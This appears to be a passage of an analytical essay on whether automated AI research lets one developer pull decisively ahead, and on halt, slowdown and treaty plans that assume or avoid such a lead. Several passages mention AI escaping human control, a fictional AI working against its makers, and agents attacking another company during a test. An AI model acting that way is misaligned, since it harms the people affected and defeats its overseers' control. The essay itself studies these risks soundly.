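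The 40% to 60% figure is the share of the combinations Sytsma chose to try, not a probability, and he says that the results are not calibrated forecasts. The model assumes that advanced AI can replace human labour perfectly, works reliably and stays under control, and that the strength of each feedback never changes. It also leaves out allies and other countries. Fixed feedback strengths and the absence of allies probably make runaway leads too common in the model, because real feedbacks tend to weaken and a threatened follower looks for partners.

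In the model, self-improving AI makes it much harder for a follower that waits to stop the leader. Without self-improving AI, slowing the leader's research and its access to chips prevented the 100-fold gap in over 90% of cases, even if the follower waited until the leader earned five times as much. With self-improving AI, the same policy worked in only 12% of cases.

So far, customers have moved too easily for the first loop to lock in a leader. Axios' *The AI spending flip* (2026) used payment data from the company Ramp to track how businesses buying AI tools for the first time split their spending between OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI received 60% in early December 2025. The two were level by early January, and by mid-March Anthropic received more than 73%.

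The loop from income to chips has more support. OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding computing power faster than the industry as a whole, and Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is at least ten gigawatts of data centres. But Epoch AI also estimates that the world's stock of AI chips tripled in 2025, faster than the 2.25-fold annual growth assumed in the *Compute Forecast* that accompanies *AI 2027*. When everyone's supply grows faster, a follower needs less time to reach the number of chips the leader has today.

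### How much faster research has become

Forecasts that rely on automated research can now use measurements from inside two of the leading companies. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person a few days. By mid-August, AI agents in OpenAI's research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person there worked. Before June, the agents had worked less than the people did.

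OpenAI's follow-up report in November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimates that the share of tasks agents completed without help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, among tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours. This is a better measure of progress than hours of work, since an agent can spend a day on something useless.

The average combines very different results across tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring a training run but failed at 75% of jobs writing complex code for running models. Planning also remained a human job. In the September data, high-level planning made up very little of what agents wrote, and people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

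OpenAI's figures show how much work agents can do, not how much faster its models improve. The best evidence on the speed of improvement comes from Anthropic. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, had staff working with Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks and interviewed about fifteen employees. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, at least on well-specified tasks.

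Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. The 1.7-fold speed-up used by Lifland and colleagues seems to come from adding 80% of the extra 0.9, or about 0.7, to the baseline rate of 1.

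This result is large but uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other reasonable analyses of the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Still, the finding surprised people who follow the subject closely. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 that year. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.) In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that models Anthropic had in July were already past the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

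The futurist Ramez Naam reads the evidence differently. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he compared forecasts based on test scores with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. For 1 September, the test scores implied that the best models could complete 26.7-hour tasks with 80% reliability. From the company data, he derived about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google, so the test-based figure was 133 and 177 times as large, respectively.

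Naam is right that tests make the agents look better than they are. But the 80% standard makes the contrast look larger than it is, because agents that fail a fifth of 12-minute jobs also finish nearly half of two-to-four-hour jobs. Some of the short failures probably come from unclear or impossible requests, which even a more capable agent would fail. An agent that succeeds half the time is still useful if checking its work takes much less time than doing it.

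### What could keep rivals close

A shortage of computing power for experiments might hold back a leading project that automates its research. AI can generate ideas quickly, but finding out which ones work still requires training models. *AI 2027* allows for this. In its scenario, OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human programmers in March 2027, each working at 30 times human speed, but they make its research only 4 times as fast. OpenAI likewise calls computing power a "gating factor" that may matter more as other bottlenecks disappear.

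A shortage of chips would slow takeoff, but it would not necessarily keep developers level. Automated researchers run on the same chips as experiments, so a company with more chips can now run more researchers too. By the autumn, OpenAI's median researcher was using $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or $600,000 over 250 working days, which is several times what DeepSeek pays a junior researcher. The shortage should slow the leading American companies about equally, since their chip supplies differ by a factor of two or so, but it should widen the gap between them and Chinese developers.

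METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress at Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year. This counts against the objection in the short run, but outsiders cannot check the reasoning because Anthropic removed the bottleneck analysis from the published version.

Diminishing returns would do more to keep rivals close, because they determine whether runaway growth happens at all. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) argues that each further improvement in AI takes more effort and resources than the last. He estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He expects the case from the earlier example in which successive doublings take 4, 6 and 9 months.

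When Naam wrote this in September, he could still say there was no sign of runaway acceleration. METR's study weakens that point but does not refute his estimate. A company can double its pace by handing routine work to AI, then stay at that pace for years because the remaining work is harder to hand over. One doubling is therefore compatible with both Naam's estimate and runaway acceleration. A second doubling within the next year would be much harder to reconcile with his estimate.

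The forecasts also depend on the leader automating its research well before its rivals do. But OpenAI and Anthropic are automating theirs at the same time, and anyone can buy the tools. PostTrainBench tests how much an AI agent can improve a small open-weight model in ten hours on one chip. Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, lists the best scores over time in his newsletter *Import AI 468*: 9.9% for an Anthropic model of September 2025, 23.2% for another by March 2026, and 41.8% for Claude Fable 5. However, the start-up Intology held the record of 44.7% with its own research software built around Claude Opus 5, a weaker model that scored 34.1% without it.

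So a small company had used Anthropic's second-best model to beat its best one at automated research. On a version of the test that allows much more computation, the open-weight Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 42.7% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 44.3%. Intology scored 51.6%, using over 4,000 chip-hours. The tests involve small models and narrow tasks, and nobody outside the leading companies can run such tests on a frontier training run. Even so, followers seem too close to the leader in their ability to automate research for its lead to grow quickly.

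Finally, rivals still copy one another. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the Transformer, left Google for OpenAI, The Information reported. Someone in his position knows what Google's automated systems have tried and what worked. Such moves might matter less in time if AI systems make most discoveries and few people know them all. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain limits knowledge of its best model to a small group, but spies still get the secrets out until August 2027.

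Anthropic is already guarding this kind of knowledge. It redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove what "could accelerate other AI developers", as METR quotes the company. Anthropic evidently believes that its rivals lack some of this knowledge and would benefit if it leaked.

### Whether any lead has grown so far

Among the leading American companies, no lead has visibly grown as research became more automated. The clearest hint of a growing lead is that METR's figure for the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. This could mean that Anthropic was pulling ahead. If Anthropic had progressed at 1.9 times the old pace for a year while the others progressed at 1.4 times, it would have gained six months on them at the old pace, or more than three months at its new pace.

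No company had a lead of that size in the autumn 2026 rankings, in which Google briefly overtook Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offered two more ordinary explanations for Anthropic's acceleration. Anthropic's older scores may be too low, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. Either would make the acceleration look larger than it was.

Chinese developers lost ground that autumn. Automated research may have contributed, but the crackdown on distillation and tighter chip rules came at the same time, and there is clearer evidence of their effects. Epoch AI's estimate of the gap between closed and open-weight models rose only from 7 points to 8 between October 2025 and May 2026. If the time lag had stayed the same while progress ran 1.4 times as fast, the gap should have grown to about 10 points. The two estimates are too rough to rule out an increase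 that large, but they provide no evidence of one.

All of these comparisons use released models, but the acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue for a single jump in the spring of 2026 and otherwise steady progress. If other companies' unreleased models have not accelerated as much, a lead may be forming that does not appear in any ranking. Some of Naam's critics suggest that Anthropic is simply far ahead of OpenAI and Google, but Anthropic has published too little about its agents' performance on real work for anyone to test the idea.

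The present closeness is also compatible with the forecasts. On the curve 1/(T − t), the pace of progress doubles between 24 and 12 months before T. A developer whose pace had just doubled within a year would therefore be about 12 months from T, where a four-month lead still gives a ratio of only 1.33. That date is unreliable, since a single doubling fits many curves. But in the model, nearly all of the widening happens in the last few months, so people who expect a runaway lead and people who don't should both expect rivals to be close in December 2026.

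## Safety plans that depend on a leader with time to spare

Some people wanted one project to be far ahead so that it would have time to be careful. In their plan, the leader slows down at the dangerous part of the takeoff, makes its systems safe, and resumes while still ahead. The plan works only if the safety work takes less time than rivals need to catch up.

### How large a lead each plan needs

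Bostrom explained in *Superintelligence* that a project that fears being overtaken puts speed ahead of safety, and that the pressure to do so grows as the race gets closer. He meant a lead over the next project, whoever that was, and didn't say how many months would be enough. A project can also feel this pressure without a close rival, as the Allies did when they hurried to build the atomic bomb because they wrongly believed Germany might be near to having one. A leader therefore has to know that it is ahead, which is hard when rivals hold back their best models, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview.

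OpenAI's charter of April 2018 included a plan for ending a close race. If another "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project came close to building human-level general AI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". This plan requires no minimum lead, since it creates one by removing a competitor, but it removes only OpenAI. If OpenAI had stopped competing to help Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, Google would still have been a few weeks behind. OpenAI would also have had to decide which rival to help, and the charter left the details to case-by-case agreements.

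In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wanted the United States and its allies to have a "healthy lead" over China of about two years. With a lead of only two months, he wrote, they would have no margin for safety and would race through the intelligence explosion as fast as they could. With two years, they could give up part of the lead for safety, for instance by delaying for six months in the middle of the explosion or by using much of their computing power for safety research.

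He also expected the lead to be decisive militarily. In the Gulf War, the coalition had technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's, and it lost 292 soldiers while killing 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis. He thought a lead of one to three years could create a similar mismatch if superintelligence compressed a century of military progress into less than a decade. Under his plan, once it was clear that the United States would win, it would offer China a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in return for accepting safety rules. The plan therefore needs a lead large enough to allow a delay and to make China give up the race.

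In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the fictional OpenBrain has a lead of only two months. It finds evidence that its best AI is working against it, and the committee in charge votes to slow down. To avoid losing to China, the American president uses emergency powers to shut down the other American projects and transfer most of their computing power to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power from 20% to 50%. OpenBrain then returns to an older model and builds safer successors whose reasoning people can read. This works in the story, but it leaves a very small group in control. Rodriguez and Cox describe the scenario's two endings as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power.

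A government could also merge its developers before any emergency. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines whether this would help. Pooled computing power would speed up the combined project, and the larger lead over China would let it go more slowly later. But China might merge its own projects in response, try harder to steal the model, or blockade Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. A large government project might also be bureaucratic and less inventive. And if politicians had justified the merger as a way to beat China, they might find it harder to order a pause, even with time to spare. Forethought tentatively concluded that merging would probably do more harm than good, mostly because it would concentrate power.

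The gain in time would also be modest. At the end of 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division together had about 3.5 times OpenAI's computing power. If effective compute grows 40-fold a year, a 3.5-fold advantage amounts to about four months of lead time, before subtracting any time lost to bureaucracy or China's response.

### How long a leader could halt

*How to pace the US frontier*, published by the AI Futures Project in August 2026, gives the most relevant estimate of the time available. It puts the American lead over China at 4 to 8 months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American developers halted. Catching up would take longer than the current lead because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using American algorithms.

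Gan's formula for catch-up time gives how long a leader could halt before a follower catches up. Suppose a follower is keeping pace 6 months behind. Half its progress comes from its own research and half from diffusion, meaning what it learns from the leader. Diffusion then closes a twelfth of the remaining gap each month, and the follower catches up about 8.3 months (12 × ln 2) after the leader halts. If four-fifths of the follower's progress came from the leader, catching up would take 12.1 months. The table repeats the calculation for other leads.

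| Lead before the halt | Follower takes nothing from the leader | Takes half its progress | Takes four-fifths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks | 3 weeks | 4 weeks | 6 weeks |
| 2 months | 2 months | 2.8 months | 4 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | 8.3 months | 12.1 months |
| 12 months | 12 months | 16.6 months | 24.1 months |

The American lead over China in 2026 was therefore long enough for the six-month delay Aschenbrenner had in mind, but he also wanted to be well ahead afterwards. Under the most favourable assumption in the table, a six-month halt would shrink a six-month gap to 1.9 months' worth of progress, and he said a lead of about that size leaves no margin.

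The first row matters more to a single company. If another American developer is three weeks behind Anthropic, even a large lead over China doesn't give Anthropic time to stop. Anthropic would lose first place after a few weeks, and other developers would keep advancing the frontier. American developers could use their lead over China to halt only if all the leading ones took part.

The AI Futures Project therefore wants the government to slow all the companies at once. In an emergency, the government could require them to use all their computing power to serve customers, which would leave none for training. A milder rule might reserve 70% for customers and 25% for safety research whose results the company has to publish. Another would bar companies from using models less than nine months old for AI research. Under the group's preferred system, which would take longest to set up, independent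 assessors would estimate each company's risk of causing a catastrophe, and the government would cap that risk at, say, 1% a month.

Gan used the model to estimate how much such a halt would reduce the risk. He started from the AI Futures Project's judgement that a full-speed takeoff carries a 75% chance of AI escaping human control. Adding a racing follower raises the chance of catastrophe to 80%. If the leader halts for 12 months and uses the time for safety research, that chance falls to 29%. These numbers illustrate a pessimistic scenario, so comparing them is more useful than relying on any one of them.

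To get the 29%, Gan also assumes that whoever finishes the takeoff first ends the danger from everybody else's AI, perhaps by intervening to stop the other project. If the follower also finishes, with its own weaker safety work, the chance of catastrophe is 94% with the halt and 99% without it. Nearly all the benefit of the careful leader's halt therefore depends on the leader being able to end the danger from its rival afterwards. The plan needs something close to a decisive strategic advantage as well as time.

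A leader could also slow down instead of halting. In Gan's scenario, developers normally use half their computing power for research on more capable models, and a leader that cut this to just under 1% would still stay ahead. But the leader would take so long that most of the remaining risk would come from the follower. Gan found a better result, a 41% chance of catastrophe, when the leader used 5% of its computing power for this research and 25% for safety.

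When to slow down is less clear. The AI Futures Project wants to spend most of the extra time near the end of the takeoff, when AI is more dangerous and more useful for safety research. A cap on monthly risk would have that effect. In Gan's model, such a cap makes the leader's project safer but raises the worldwide chance of catastrophe from 80% to 97%, because the unrestrained follower catches up just when its AI is most dangerous. The advice to slow down late therefore makes more sense if the follower slows down too. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that extra time at lower levels of AI capability may be better if rivals can easily steal or distil the leader's models.

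Governments could lengthen the possible halt by making it harder for the follower to catch up. In Gan's scenario, halving the rate of diffusion, for example through better security, adds 2.9 months to the 12-month halt. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter, as chip controls might, adds 1.5 months. Each gain is far short of the 12 extra months needed for a 24-month halt.

### What developers have promised

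In their later safety policies, companies are much more cautious about giving way to a rival than OpenAI was in its charter. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI kept the option of relaxing its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the danger. Google DeepMind wrote in its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

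Anthropic had promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 it replaced this with a narrower promise to delay development if it considered itself the leader and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. This made the careful leader's plan company policy. The promise applies only while the company believes it is ahead, and in the autumn of 2026 a company could, in good faith, have changed its mind several times about whether it was.

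None of these clauses is unreasonable for a company acting alone. If a rival is about to release an equally dangerous system, a developer that holds back may lose customers and protect nobody. But if every developer reasons this way, the least careful one near the frontier can set the standard for the rest.

On 12 September 2026 the heads of the leading companies tried a different approach. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers had to slow the improvement of their models. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. He said developers should act now because AI was speeding up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked another company during a test that summer. Slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, he added, because the models of that time were too weak for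 researchers to learn much about the dangers from them.

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay within nine hours. But the only step Anthropic committed to alone was giving outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access. Amodei wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on limits, and noted that some forms of coordination would need government support because of legal obstacles. OpenAI had also moved away from relying on one company's choice, writing in a proposal for federal rules that no single laboratory should decide the pace of AI.

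Even this joint plan depends on a lead. Berkowitz quotes Amodei as expecting any slowdown in democracies to be "limited by the lead that U.S. companies have" over China. In the worked example, a six-month lead would allow one extra year only if the follower depended heavily on American models, and that year would use up the whole lead. Two extra years would require a lead of about a year, longer than almost any lead measured in 2026. Amodei's upper figure therefore requires Chinese cooperation or a much larger lead.

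David Sacks, the former White House adviser, objected that slowing down would let China catch up, and dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. The AI Futures Project replies that an American slowdown would also slow China, because China would have less to distil and steal. It also argues that if American companies race to superhuman AI while their security is weak, China might get the result almost at once, so a developer that slowed down and improved its security could end up with a larger lead when it mattered. This second reply is convincing only if companies spend the time on security.

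### Whether seeking a lead defeats its purpose

A country that is about to fall permanently behind has a strong reason to stop the leader. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, builds a theory of deterrence on this. They expect a state that sees a rival trying to gain dominance through AI to sabotage the attempt, first through spying and cyberattacks and, if those fail, by attacking data centres. They call the resulting standoff *mutual assured AI malfunction*, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. This makes pausing risky for a careful leader, because a pause gives its rivals more time to attack. If the leader announces a year of safety research while plainly ahead, its rivals also learn how much time they have to act.

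This kind of deterrence depends on the rival noticing the bid in time, finding the right data centres and being willing to risk war with a nuclear power. If a takeoff lasts weeks, or the leader hides its progress, the rival's attack may come too late. These weaknesses make sabotage less certain to succeed, but they do little to reassure a leader, since an unsure rival may strike early.

Aschenbrenner himself expected "tremendous" incentives for first strikes, at least at the beginning, because there would be limited time to disable an enemy's computers. He argued that a clear enough lead would persuade China to accept a deal instead. But China would have the most reason to attack just before the lead became clear, and he did not explain how the United States would get through that period safely.

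In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the assumptions used to justify a race to superintelligence are reasons not to race. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, rivals have reason to start a war to prevent its development. If it is that powerful, its makers may also fail to control it, and a race leaves them less time to learn how. Even if a country won safely, the few people in charge of the system might no longer answer to anyone. Katzke and Futerman conclude that each great power would prefer that nobody build superintelligence, and that their problem is a lack of trust.

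Someone who wants a lead can accept much of this and still doubt the conclusion. China may not believe that superintelligence is uncontrollable, or that the United States believes it. In that case, giving up the lead would leave the danger in place and take away the time to deal with it. Anthropic made a related argument in a 2026 essay on AI leadership, which said that the countries that build the most capable systems will shape the rules for everyone, and that those countries should be democracies.

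Gilad Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) disputes the assumption that a lead lasts. Abiri argues that governments that drop safety rules to stay ahead give up lasting protection for an advantage that disappears within months. He cites a fall in the gap between American and Chinese models from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Differences in test scores are a poor measure of a lead, but the measured lags in months also support him. A defender of plans that rely on a lead can reply that a careful leader needs only a few months, provided they come at the right time. That answers the claim that short leads are worthless, but it doesn't justify abandoning safety rules years in advance to get one, since most of the gain will be gone before the leader needs it.

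### Plans that need no leader

If nobody can rely on being far ahead, the obvious alternative is for competitors to slow down together. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to prepare for this through international coordination, according to IFP. The same month, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* set out "Plan A", a scenario that recommends what governments should do rather than predicting what they will. In this scenario, a deal delays the arrival of superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

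In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race. They let AI improve gradually, pause at about the level of top human experts in 2035 and restart in 2040. Each country declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and large training runs take place only where inspectors can see them. All AI research is open. Thomas Larsen, who led the project, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the aim was to spread the change over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. Rodriguez and Cox report that the economy in the scenario still roughly doubles every year despite the delay.

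Plan A replaces the assumption of a long lead with three others: that both governments want a deal, that inspectors can find secret projects, and that each side can respond to cheating before it is too late. The third again depends on how long it takes to catch up. Gan's paper mainly analyses this problem, as a game between two countries. With his illustrative values, a joint pause is worth 2.5 to each country and an open race 1.0. If one country secretly advances while the other waits, the first gets 3.2 and the second 0.6.

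If inspectors catch a secret advance in time, the other country restarts and both are back in the race, with 1.0 each. A country therefore gains by cheating only if the chance of getting caught is below 32%, since a 32% chance of 1.0 and a 68% chance of 3.2 average about 2.5. Inspections can deter cheating even if they miss most of it. But they have to detect it within the time the follower needs to catch up, and that time shrinks during the pause because both countries keep adding chips.

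| Months into the joint pause | Time a secret project needs to catch up |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months |
| 12 | 8.6 months |
| 24 | 5.7 months |

The shorter the catch-up time, the more intensive and expensive the inspections have to be. In the main example, inspections cost more than the deal is worth to either country once the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. If both countries also do the same amount of safety research and let inspectors verify it, the agreement lasts until month 25.5. Halving the cost of inspections extends the original agreement to month 31.8, and doubling it prevents any agreement from the start. Gan chose the values of the outcomes and the cost of inspections for illustration, so these dates are not forecasts of how long a treaty would last.

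Such a deal is also harder for close rivals. If the countries are equal, any progress puts a secret project ahead, so an agreement is possible only if a small lead would not be decisive. In Gan's example, an agreement can last about a year if a cheater would need 12 months of full-speed progress to dominate, but it cannot start if 6 months would be enough. A deal between equals therefore depends on the old forecast being wrong about how quickly a lead turns into power.

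It also depends on how dangerous governments think cheating would be for the cheater. Gan assumes that a lone breakout has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe. If a government put that chance above 34% and nothing else changed, breaking out would be worth less to it than the pause, so it would have no reason to cheat. Katzke and Futerman would then be right that the main problem is trust. But if a race looks too deadly, a country that discovers cheating may prefer to keep waiting, and its threat to restart would then fail to deter cheating. With the 80% risk in Gan's scenario, an agreement becomes workable only after about six months of safety research and stops being workable after ten.

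Plan A's five-year pause is far longer than any of these periods. Plan A warns that chips accumulated during the pause could cause a very fast takeoff if the agreement collapsed, so it proposes *mutually assured compute destruction*, an arrangement for destroying computing power in that event. Such a measure, which Gan's game doesn't include, could relieve the time pressure if both sides trusted it to work, but each would have to accept a standing threat to some of its most valuable infrastructure.

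In 2024, Aschenbrenner dismissed a treaty because breaking out of it would be too easy and too rewarding. He argued that nuclear arms control worked in the 1980s because each side kept thousands of weapons, so a little cheating didn't affect the balance. If a few months' lead in AI is decisive, a little cheating could be enough to win. This objection is strong for the last stage of a takeoff, but weaker for an agreement that starts earlier, as Plan A does, while months of secret work would still bring only a modest advantage.

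In an August 2026 interview with Lawfare, Larsen's co-author Kokotajlo regretted that almost nothing important happens in the scenario until the deal with China. He now thinks the United States would be more likely to get a deal if it had already introduced a good version of the rules at home. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reported that China first reacted to the American companies' proposals by calling them a "Cold War tactic". IFP recommends using the existing talks between the two governments to prepare verification methods now, before either side has agreed to slow down.
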